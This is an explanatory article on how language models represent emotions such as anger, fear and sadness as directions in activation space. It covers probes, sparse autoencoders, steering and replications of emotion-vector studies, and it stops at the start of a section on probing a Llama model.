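# Emotion features in language models: whether anger, fear and sadness have their own directions in activation space

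## Activations, directions and emotion categories

Emotion features are patterns inside a language model that correspond to particular emotions, such as anger, fear or sadness. A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of human writing to predict how a text continues. Much of that writing is about people in some emotional state, and an angry customer's next sentence differs from a contented one's. A model that predicts both sentences well probably represents the difference internally. Researchers want to know whether it has a separate pattern for each emotion or something coarser, such as one scale from unpleasant to pleasant with anger, fear and sadness all near the unpleasant end.

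These experiments examine how models represent emotion concepts and leave open whether models feel anything. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they state explicitly that their results do not imply subjective experience.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

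A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, usually thousands long. Each list passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list instead of overwriting it. The running total is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the main channel that layers read from and write to. Because the stream is a sum, whatever an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by the *unembedding* matrix to get a score, called a *logit*, for every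 token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *direction* is a line in that space, written as a list of the same size and scaled to have length 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the *projection*, which is how far the activation lies along the direction.

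Suppose a model has only three numbers per token, its anger direction is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), and the activation at some token is (3, 6, 6). The projection is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. *Cosine similarity* divides this by the length of the activation, which is 9, and gives 0.89. If every number in the activation doubles, the projection doubles to 16 and the cosine stays at 0.89. The projection measures how much of the direction is present in the activation, while the cosine measures only how closely the activation lines up with the direction.

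Suppose the same model also has a fear direction, (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The activation (3, 6, 6) is exactly nine times this direction, so it contains only fear. It still scores 8 on anger, because the anger and fear directions have a cosine similarity of 0.89. This kind of overlap causes much of the difficulty in this field.

### Superposition, and why single neurons are hard to read

There is no reason to expect any single number in a residual stream activation to stand for anger. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could apply an invertible linear transformation to the space and undo it in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically even though every individual number meant something different. Neurons differ because each applies a nonlinear function to its own number, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with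 individual neurons. Many neurons still respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity.

The explanation that Elhage and colleagues explore has two parts. The first is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength. This format suits a neural network because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept represented this way in a single step. The second is *superposition*, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little.

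In its simplest demonstration, "Toy Models of Superposition" trains a network to compress five concepts into two numbers. When the concepts are often active, the network represents the two most important as directions at right angles and drops the rest. When each concept is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so when one concept is active, its neighbours seem slightly active too. This interference causes little error because rare concepts are seldom active together.

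Real activation spaces have much more room, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues studied tiny networks on synthetic data, and they call it very unclear what generalises to real ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of later theory, reports that when directions overlap, a single linear map can recover every possible combination of active concepts only if the layer's width grows nearly with the square of their number. Projection is a linear readout of this kind, so some leakage between emotion readings would not be surprising.

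### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers therefore have to find the directions somehow. They can pick an emotion in advance and compute a direction from labelled text, or they can train a second network to find directions without labels. The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does the latter. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a strength for each feature $i$:

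$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

The learned weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ measure how well the activation matches the feature, and $b_i$ shifts the threshold. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature stays off unless the match is good enough. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that are on:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

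Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, $F$ is the number of features in the learned set, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant offset. Training minimises

$$\mathrm{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = |\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}|^2 + \lambda\,\bigl(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_1| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_F|\bigr)$$

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength, with $\lambda$ setting the price, and this pushes the SAE to explain each activation with few features. The factor $|\mathbf{d}_i|$, the length of the feature's direction, closes a loophole. Without it, training could shrink $f_i$ and lengthen $\mathbf{d}_i$ to match, and so lower the charge without using fewer features.

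Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and their reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

The number of features an SAE learns also affects what counts as one feature. A San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Anger might similarly split into features such as irritation and outrage, and "the anger feature" would then depend on the SAE used. A missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, because the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model could list them all. Others, including Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*,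 have since used SAEs to catalogue emotion features.

### Reading a model and intervening on it

The simplest way to get a direction from labelled text is to average activations. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) takes 7,417 Reddit comments, each with one emotion label, and computes the mean activation for each of eight emotions. Subtracting the average of the other seven means from the anger mean gives an *emotion vector* for anger.

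A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. It is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. The weights also form a direction, which may differ from the direction found by averaging.

The *logit lens* shows which output words a direction favours. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. A sadness direction would ideally favour words like "grief" and "tears". The method assumes that middle layers represent information in roughly the same way as the last layer, which may not be true. *MicroLens* (2026) mentions a variant, the tuned lens, that learns a separate correction for each layer.

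*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. In the three-number model, adding three units of anger to (3, 6, 6) gives (5, 7, 8) and raises the anger reading from 8 to 11. Sofroniew and colleagues state steering strengths relative to the average length of an activation, so a strength of 0.5 means adding a vector half that long. Adding too long a vector can push the activations outside the range that occurred in training, and odd output may then be due more to that disturbance than to the emotion.

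*Ablation* removes something from a model's activations. A researcher can set one SAE feature's strength to zero, or subtract an activation's component along a plain direction. In the three-number model, subtracting all 8 units of anger also cuts the fear reading from 9 to about 1.9, though the activation originally contained only fear. *reward-lens* (2026) warns that replacing a whole model component's output with zeros produces activations outside the model's normal range.

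*Activation patching* avoids some of this by using values the model produced. The researcher runs the model on two matched inputs, "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", and copies activations from one run into the other. If copying activations from the first run into the second produces the positive answer, those activations are sufficient for it. If copying from the second run into the first destroys the positive answer, the activations that were replaced are necessary for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two tests can pick out different components. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that the choice of prompts and output measure also matters.

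### Early history

The early work, now mostly of historical interest, was on sentiment, meaning positive or negative tone. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 82 million Amazon reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier using all the units. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value made the network generate reviews with that sentiment, though some of the negative ones contained cheerful sentences. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a sentiment direction in small transformers. Five methods of computing it gave similar directions, and ablating it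 removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy on a set of film-review phrases. Templeton and colleagues then produced the first large SAE catalogue, from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which included a sadness feature. When a prompt said that John wants to be alone and ended with "John feels", this was one of the two features that contributed most to predicting "sad" rather than "happy".

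### Two ways to sort emotions

Sentiment needs one axis, but for emotions researchers borrow categories from psychology, mainly from two traditions that *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) summarises. In the discrete tradition, which studies usually credit to Paul Ekman, emotions are distinct kinds. His *basic emotions* are anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. In the continuous tradition, emotions are positions in a space, and James Russell's *circumplex* arranges them on a plane with two axes. *Valence* is how pleasant an emotion is, and *arousal* is how intense or energetic it is, from relaxed to agitated.

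Both psychologists were describing people, but each scheme suggests a prediction about language models. If the six basic emotions are separate inside a model, each should have its own direction, with low cosine similarity to the others, and ablating the fear direction should leave anger mostly unchanged. If emotions vary only in valence and arousal, two directions should be enough. Anger and fear, both unpleasant and intense, would then nearly coincide. Sadness would share their valence but have much lower arousal, and joy would point away from all three. One could still compute an "anger direction", but it would only be a blend of valence and arousal. Some versions of this second scheme add a third axis, dominance, for how much control a person has over the situation, which could separate anger from fear.

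A model's emotion vectors can be organized partly by valence and arousal. In the vectors from Sofroniew and colleagues, the two largest axes of variation correlate with human ratings of valence (0.81) and arousal (0.66), but together account for only 41% of the variance.

Neuroscientists have a related dispute about whether each emotion has its own brain region or emerges from general-purpose processes spread across the brain. Reichman and colleagues favor the second view for language models because they found emotional content spread over many neurons and layers. That finding is compatible with separate directions, since a direction can combine the activity of thousands of neurons and still be specific to one emotion.

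### Five tests of "anger has its own direction"

The claim that anger has its own direction could mean any of five things, and each calls for a different experiment.

1. One can read anger out of the model. A projection or a probe separates angry text from other text.
2. The direction is specific to anger. It stays low on fear, disgust and sadness, and on calm text that happens to share a topic or style with the angry examples.
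3. The direction causes angry output. Steering along it makes the model's text angrier, and ablating it makes the text less angry.
4. The direction persists across layers, so that what holds at one depth also holds at others.
5. The direction combines predictably with others. The effect of adding anger and sadness together follows from the effect of adding each alone.

A readout can succeed without being specific to one emotion. For example, a direction that represents only valence separates angry text from happy text very well. Probes can also rely on quirks of their training data. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect which of fifteen emotions a speaker had, including emotions the speaker did not express. Its accuracy on held-out examples ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the scenario, compared with under 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated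 it most had little discernible emotional content.

A direction can be specific and still have no effect on the model's output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions that distinguish two prompts perfectly but that no later component uses. Tigges and colleagues found a milder version in practice. Their logistic-regression direction was the best of five at classifying words by sentiment, with 89% accuracy, but patching along it on real film-review phrases flipped only 16.8% of the model's answers. A direction they had trained to change the output was slightly less accurate at classification, at 86%, but flipped 53.5% of answers. The classification and patching tests used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a starker case, in which mechanistic methods could not correct the model's errors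 even though its internal representations were near-perfect.

Steering a model with a direction that mixes anger with general unpleasantness may well produce angry text, so a causal effect is not evidence that a direction is specific to anger. Templeton and colleagues therefore treat specificity and causal effect as separate claims to establish for each feature.

Steering at one layer shows that later layers respond to the direction at that layer, but it gives little evidence about other depths. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found that the word "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" registered as negative after the first layer and as positive by the tenth, once the model had taken the negation into account. The same direction therefore tracked a word early on and a phrase later. Saying that an anger direction "persists" across layers could mean that a single direction keeps working at every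 depth, which is persistence in the strict sense, or that each layer has its own anger direction that works equally well.

A direction can be stable across conditions and still miss most of what changes in any one text, which matters when adding emotion directions together. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared activations in three families of models for positive and negative versions of the same events, written in four tones and for four audiences. On average, going from negative to positive moved the activations in nearly the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. But in individual pairs, that direction captured only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the change. Part of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience. If anger and sadness behave like this,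 the sum of their average directions leaves out most of what distinguishes a particular angry and sad text. Later layers also apply nonlinear functions to the sum, so two directions that each steer well alone may have unexpected effects together.

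## Computing an emotion direction by averaging activations

Subtracting the average activation over other texts from the average over angry texts should leave what distinguishes the angry texts, which may include more than anger. They may also have shorter sentences or more office scenes, and nearly all of them are unpleasant. Sofroniew and colleagues designed a method for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that removes several such confounds, and most later studies have used it as their reference point.

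### From stories to vectors

For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", Claude wrote stories about a character who feels that emotion. It wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. Because the topics are the same for every emotion, most of the topic content cancels when the researchers subtract one emotion's average activation from another's.

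The stories show the emotion without naming it, because otherwise the average might mainly capture a word such as "angry". Sofroniew and colleagues inspected ten stories for each of thirty emotions to confirm that they showed the intended emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude write a new set of the same size from the same prompt and hand-checked 300 of the stories. Of these, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, and none used the word for it. Hollowell was the only checker, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed.

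The researchers then ran the model on every story and recorded the residual stream activation $\mathbf{x}_{s,t}$ at each token $t$ of story $s$. They did this at each layer, though most of their results come from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. For a story with $T_s$ tokens, the average activation is

$$\mathbf{a}_s = \frac{1}{T_s - 49}\sum_{t=50}^{T_s}\mathbf{x}_{s,t}$$

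The sum starts at the 50th token because the opening of a story may not yet show how the character feels. Averaging these vectors over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$ gives a mean $\mathbf{m}_e$.

This mean still contains everything that the stories for all emotions share, such as being short pieces of English fiction about one character. Subtracting the average over all 171 emotions removes it:

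$$\mathbf{u}_e = \mathbf{m}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\mathbf{m}_{e'}$$

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* subtracts the average of the other emotions instead of the average of all $K$ emotions. The resulting vector points in the same direction as $\mathbf{u}_e$ but is $K/(K-1)$ times as long.

Some confounds differ between emotions and therefore survive the subtraction. If angry stories have shorter sentences than the rest, $\mathbf{u}_e$ for anger will include a preference for short sentences. To remove such differences, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the activations. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. They took enough of these components, $\mathbf{p}_1$ to $\mathbf{p}_J$, to explain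 50% of the variance in the neutral activations, and subtracted each emotion vector's projection onto them:

$$\mathbf{v}_e = \mathbf{u}_e - \sum_{j=1}^{J}(\mathbf{u}_e\cdot\mathbf{p}_j)\,\mathbf{p}_j$$

Neutral transcripts vary in style, format and subject but hardly in emotion, so their main components should mostly capture things an emotion vector should not contain. The 50% threshold is a judgement call. In Hollowell's replication, this step removed 18% of the variance in the raw vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it reduced some token-to-token fluctuation, but that their qualitative findings held without it. The step can also remove too much. "Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?" found that cleaned vectors in two small Qwen2.5 models detected emotions better and aligned more closely with valence, but did not consistently improve sentiment classification.

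Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a similar method could extract vectors for many concepts other than emotions, and they do not claim that models represent emotions more strongly than hunger or physical soreness.

### A worked example with anger and fear

None of these steps removes unpleasantness from an emotion's direction, and a small example shows why. Suppose a model's activation at each token has only four numbers, and the word list has only four emotions. The first number is high in any story, the second measures unpleasantness, the third is specific to anger and the fourth to fear.

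| Emotion | Average activation | After subtracting the mean | After also removing unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | (10, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Fear | (10, 3, 0, 1) | (0, 3, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Calm | (10, −3, −1, 0) | (0, −3, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 0) |
| Confidence | (10, −3, 0, −1) | (0, −3, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 0, −1) |

The first number dominates the raw averages, so anger and fear have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and even anger and calm reach 0.82. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0, 0, 0), lowers the similarity between anger and calm to −1. Anger and fear still have a similarity of 0.90 because both vectors consist mostly of unpleasantness, the second number. An average fearful story would score 2.85 on the anger direction, against 3.16 for an average angry one. The similarity between anger and fear falls to 0 only after we also set the second number to zero.

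Projecting out the main components of activations on neutral text would not remove unpleasantness from an emotion direction. Unpleasantness barely varies in neutral text, so it would not be among those components.

The result also depends on which words are on the list. If the list contained only anger and fear, the mean would be (10, 3, 0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it would remove unpleasantness completely. The two vectors would then be exact opposites, with a similarity of −1 instead of 0.90, even though the model had not changed. An anger vector computed this way represents anger relative to the other emotions on the list, so similarities from studies with different lists may not be comparable.

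A real model has no single number labelled "unpleasantness", so a researcher would have to estimate its direction, for example from the first principal component of the emotion vectors, and then subtract it. This makes sense for telling anger from fear, but less so for finding angry passages among neutral ones, since unpleasantness is arguably part of anger.

### Checking the vectors on other text

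A vector computed from stories might capture something specific to those stories. To check this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran Claude on large public collections of documents and chat logs, and found that the passages with the highest projection onto each vector illustrated the matching emotion.

Hollowell ran the same check on Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, and found it rather coarse. High readings covered emotionally relevant stretches of text, but at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own. Even when a document contained the word for the emotion, the peak landed on that word only 6.1% of the time. This is some evidence that the vectors do more than detect particular words, and it fits the earlier finding by Tigges and colleagues that models gather information about sentiment at neutral tokens such as punctuation and names. But it also means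 that a single highlighted token is a poor guide to what a vector represents.

The logit lens gave clearer results in Claude. The five tokens that the "angry" vector promotes most are "anger", "angry", "rage", "fury" and a swear word. The top five for "afraid" include "panic", "terror" and fragments that probably belong to "tremble" and "paranoid", and those for "sad" include "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The three lists have no token in common. The tokens that the vectors suppress are much more alike. They include "exciting" and "adventure" for "angry", "enthusiasm" and "enjoyed" for "afraid", and "excited" and "excitement" for "sad". We would expect this if each vector combined a specific part with a shared unpleasant part, as in the worked example.

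Closer neighbours overlap more. "Afraid" and "nervous" both promote the fragment "trem".

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote twelve user messages, each suggesting one emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died. In another, the user hears someone breaking into the apartment, and their phone is almost dead. They measured the activation just before Claude's reply and computed its cosine similarity with twelve emotion vectors. Each message generally matched the vector for its own emotion best. But the "loving" vector was active for all twelve, probably because Claude was about to answer kindly, so the readings at that position may reflect the coming reply as well as the user's state. Each emotion also had only one message, and some are fairly explicit, such as the one that ends "I want to scream."

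The researchers varied one number inside a fixed sentence to rule out simple reactions to wording. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and the dose in milligrams ranges from safe to dangerous. The vector readings changed with the dose, so they must depend at least partly on what the sentence implies.

### Clusters and main axes

Among Claude's 171 emotion vectors, fear is close to anxiety, joy to excitement, and sadness to grief. Vectors for emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness, have negative cosine similarity.

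Subtracting the average over all emotions makes the vectors sum to zero, so each one must have a negative similarity with at least one other. But this does not determine which pairs are negative, so it is still informative that they are the pairs people would call opposites.

Sofroniew and colleagues then sorted the vectors into ten groups with k-means, an algorithm that places each vector in the group whose centre is nearest. One group contained joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third anger, hostility and frustration. K-means always returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the data has no natural boundaries. Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-27B and found recognisable families of emotions, but their boundaries were unclear. About a third of the assignments changed when the algorithm started from different random points.

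PCA finds the directions along which the emotion vectors differ most. The first component accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. The first component correlates with valence at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66. Both correlations are fairly uncertain because they use only the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.68 to 0.89 for valence and 0.46 to 0.80 for arousal.

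Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this geometry surprising and treat it as a sanity check on the vectors. They expect that a simple text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, might show similar structure if given the stories or even just the emotion words.

Hollowell tested a version of this caveat on Gemma-2-27B using its static token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that tokens start with before any layer has added context. The embeddings already contained much of the structure, including the families of emotions and which emotions were neighbours. The correlation with valence was 0.48 in the embeddings and 0.72 at the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The correlation with arousal rose more, from 0.18 to 0.67. A map with joy on one side and grief on the other is therefore weak evidence that a model computes anything about a character's emotional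 state, because the words in the stories can produce much of that map alone. Arousal is better evidence, since most of its correlation appears only after the model has processed the words together.

### Replications and the choice of stories

Hollowell used the same emotion words, story prompt, number of stories and cleaning step as the original, and changed only the model. Gemma-2-27B is a base model, so it has had no training as an assistant. Its first two components account for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, close to the figures for Claude. This geometry therefore does not require assistant training.

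The correlation with valence, 0.72, is lower than Claude's but within its margin of error. The correlation with arousal, 0.67, almost exactly matches Claude's, but Hollowell does not count this as a replication because the correlation holds only with the full set of 171 emotions and only in late layers.

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which model writes the stories. They had two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of stories, then ran both models on both sets. The table compares the correlations for these two models with those for the larger models.

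| Model | Stories | Valence, first component | Arousal, second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205,200 by Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 205,200 by Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 1,539 by Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | 1,539 by Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1,539 by Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1,539 by Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.43 |

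The figures for the two smaller models come from whichever layer gave the highest correlation, while those for Claude and Gemma-2-27B come from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through. This makes the smaller models look better by comparison, since at two-thirds depth the first component in Gemma-4-E4B barely correlates with valence.

At the best layers, valence correlations are about the same with either set of stories, but arousal correlations differ. They never exceed 0.21 with the stories by Apertus-8B and reach 0.45 with those by Gemma-4-E4B. The stories by Gemma-4-E4B gave higher arousal correlations in both models, so the difference must come from the stories rather than from each model handling its own writing better. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma-4-E4B's stories vary more in intensity, but they have not tested this.

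The method also differs from the original in ways that could weaken the arousal signal. Each emotion has nine stories instead of 1,200, and only 40 neutral texts determine which components to remove. The stories cover 100 topics in all, but each emotion's nine stories can cover at most nine, so different emotions must have stories on different topics, and differences in topic no longer cancel out. The researchers describe averaging over a story's tokens without skipping the first 49, which would mix in openings where the emotion isn't yet apparent. They also use a different set of human ratings.

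They do not mention subtracting the average over all emotions either, but the omission should not affect the correlations, because standard PCA subtracts the mean. It would matter for cosine similarities, as the raw averages in the worked example show.

The low correlations may also understate how much these models represent arousal. In Claude, arousal corresponds to a mixture of the second and third components, depending on the layer. Van der Ben and colleagues correlated arousal only with the second component, so they would miss it wherever the third component represented it instead.

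The studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say whether arousal is weaker in the smaller models because of the models themselves, the writer of the stories or the number of stories. Such studies are generally hard to compare. Hollowell cites Jeong (2026), in which implementation choices reduced agreement between studies to a correlation of about 0.02 to 0.03. Changing the kind of text does not always matter so much, though. Sofroniew and colleagues got similar results when they built vectors for Claude from dialogues instead of stories.

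### Results on text that people wrote

Language models wrote all the stories above, and their angry scenes may be more stereotyped than real angry writing. Reichman and colleagues tested whether directions from synthetic text carry over to human writing. Their synthetic dataset contains neutral sentences rewritten in several emotions, which controls for topic more tightly than separate stories do. They computed the main directions of variation with a method closely related to PCA, then compared the average activation for each emotion with its counterpart in eight human-written datasets, including English tweets, German plays and Hindi short stories.

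In the versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral that Reichman and colleagues studied, the mean cosine similarity between synthetic and human-written versions of the same emotion was 0.83 to 0.94. It was about as high for other languages as for English. They conclude that the models have a shared emotional subspace, a small set of directions that represents emotion in many kinds of text.

These similarities are limited evidence about individual emotions because they compare anger only with anger and fear only with fear. A large component common to all emotional text, like the first number in the worked example, would raise every similarity, even in a model that did not distinguish anger from fear. Probes on the same subspace measure this distinction more directly. Their mean accuracy on the human-written datasets was only 39% to 47%, though this is above chance.

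Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people have labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of each comment and subtracted the average for neutral comments. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first principal component of these vectors correlated with valence at up to 0.89. No single component correlated with arousal above 0.54.

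They then used regression to build a valence axis and an arousal axis out of several components each. This raised the correlations to 0.97 and 0.87, but those figures are hard to interpret because the regression fitted each axis to ratings of just 27 emotion words, and Llama itself had supplied the ratings. A better test compared the axes with human ratings of 44,728 English words. The valence axis correlated with these ratings at 0.71 and the arousal axis at only 0.23. Sun and colleagues think arousal depends on context, which a single word lacks. That would fit Hollowell's finding that arousal is nearly absent from token embeddings.

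The emotions form a rough circle when plotted on these two axes, as in Russell's circumplex. Sun and colleagues found similar circles in two Qwen3 models.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also used GoEmotions but measured distance differently. For each pair of emotions, they trained a probe to tell the two apart and treated higher accuracy as greater distance. They then drew a two-dimensional map that preserved these distances as well as possible. In Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, the map looked like a V, with neutral text at the tip, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. The map matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma, 17 of 32 in Mistral and 34 of 80 in Llama.

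The map of emotions forms a V when strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. Valence and arousal are then not independent, and position along the V captures much of the arrangement. Choi and Weber found support for this when they reduced the map to one dimension. Measuring distance along the V preserved much more of which emotions were neighbours than measuring straight across from arm to arm. With two or more dimensions, it made little difference. So part of what looks like an arousal axis may just be the strength of valence in either direction.

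### Separate emotions or mostly valence?

Valence is the largest axis in most of these studies, and the evidence for arousal is less consistent. But a good match with both would not show that anger has its own direction, because anger and fear have almost the same valence and arousal. When Sun and colleagues asked Llama 3.1-8B to rate emotion words from −1 to 1, anger scored −0.67 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and fear scored −0.70 and 0.80. Sadness had a much lower arousal score, −0.60.

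The human scheme of valence and arousal places anger and fear together, so whatever separates them has to lie largely outside that plane. In Claude, 59% of the variance between emotion vectors lies beyond the first two components, which leaves plenty of room for such a difference. Anger and fear may also differ within those two components. Fear and panic are at the unpleasant end of the first, while angry states stand out on the second.

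Reichman and colleagues suggest another axis that could help. They interpret their second component as dominance, with fear and sadness at the low-control end, and found something like arousal only in the fourth. They named these components from the order of a few emotions along each one, so the labels are tentative.

Choi and Weber seem at first to provide the strongest evidence for separate emotions. They used the participation ratio to measure how many dimensions share the variance in their distances. If the variance is spread equally over $n$ dimensions, the ratio is $n$. For Gemma-2-9B it was about 17. Their 20 emotions can span at most 19 dimensions, so nearly every emotion might seem to have its own dimension.

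But Choi and Weber's measure of distance makes a high ratio likely. In Gemma-2-9B, the probes were on average more than 90% accurate at every layer. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so most pairs of emotions ended up about the same distance apart. Points that are all equally far apart always need the most dimensions possible for their number. Three such points need two dimensions, and four need three. Choi and Weber attribute much of the spread to noise and variation unrelated to the task.

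They also kept only the comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, about 19% of the total for Gemma-2-9B. These are probably the clearest examples, which would make the emotions look more separable than they are in ordinary text.

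## Reading emotions with trained classifiers

Averaging describes each emotion by its typical activation, but doesn't optimize the directions to tell anger from fear. Researchers train a probe to tell emotions apart by adjusting its weights until it predicts emotion labels from activations as accurately as possible. A probe can therefore read emotions better than averaged directions do, but it can also rely on anything else in the data that correlates with the labels.

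### How a linear probe works

A linear probe has one list of weights $\mathbf{w}_e$ and one offset $b_e$ for each emotion $e$. It computes a score for each emotion from the activation $\mathbf{x}$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_e(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_e\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_e)}{\sum_{e'}\exp(\mathbf{w}_{e'}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_{e'})}$$

The classifier predicts the emotion with the highest probability. Training minimizes the average of $-\log p_y(\mathbf{x})$, where $y$ is the correct label, while the language model stays fixed.

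A probe has thousands of weights per emotion, so it can fit chance patterns in a small dataset. Researchers therefore measure its accuracy on texts held out from training. They also add a penalty for large weights to the training loss. The dense, or L2, penalty is $\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$, and the sparse, or L1, penalty is $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$, where $\lambda$ controls the penalty's strength.

If two numbers in the activation carry the same anger signal, a weight of 1 on one of them gives the same score as a weight of 0.5 on each. With $\lambda = 1$, the L1 penalty is 1 in both cases, while the L2 penalty is 1 for the single weight and 0.5 for the pair, so L2 spreads the weight across both numbers. Cutting a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the L1 penalty by 0.01 but the L2 penalty by only 0.0001. As a result, L1 sets many weights to exactly zero and L2 sets hardly any.

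A probe can do well on held-out texts just by detecting emotional words. Activations carry information about words from the earliest layers, so a probe that detects "scared" can label many fearful texts correctly even if the model has computed nothing about the situation they describe. To control for this, researchers can train a similar classifier on word counts alone, usually with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that occur in few texts. Only accuracy beyond this baseline is evidence that the activations contain more than a list of the words.

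### Ten emotions in a Llama model

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, ran this comparison on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used texts from EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset in which crowd workers describe situations that go with a given emotion, and took 400 descriptions for each of ten emotions: afraid, angry, anxious, devastated, furious, grateful, hopeful, lonely, sad and terrified. One of the angry descriptions is "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball."

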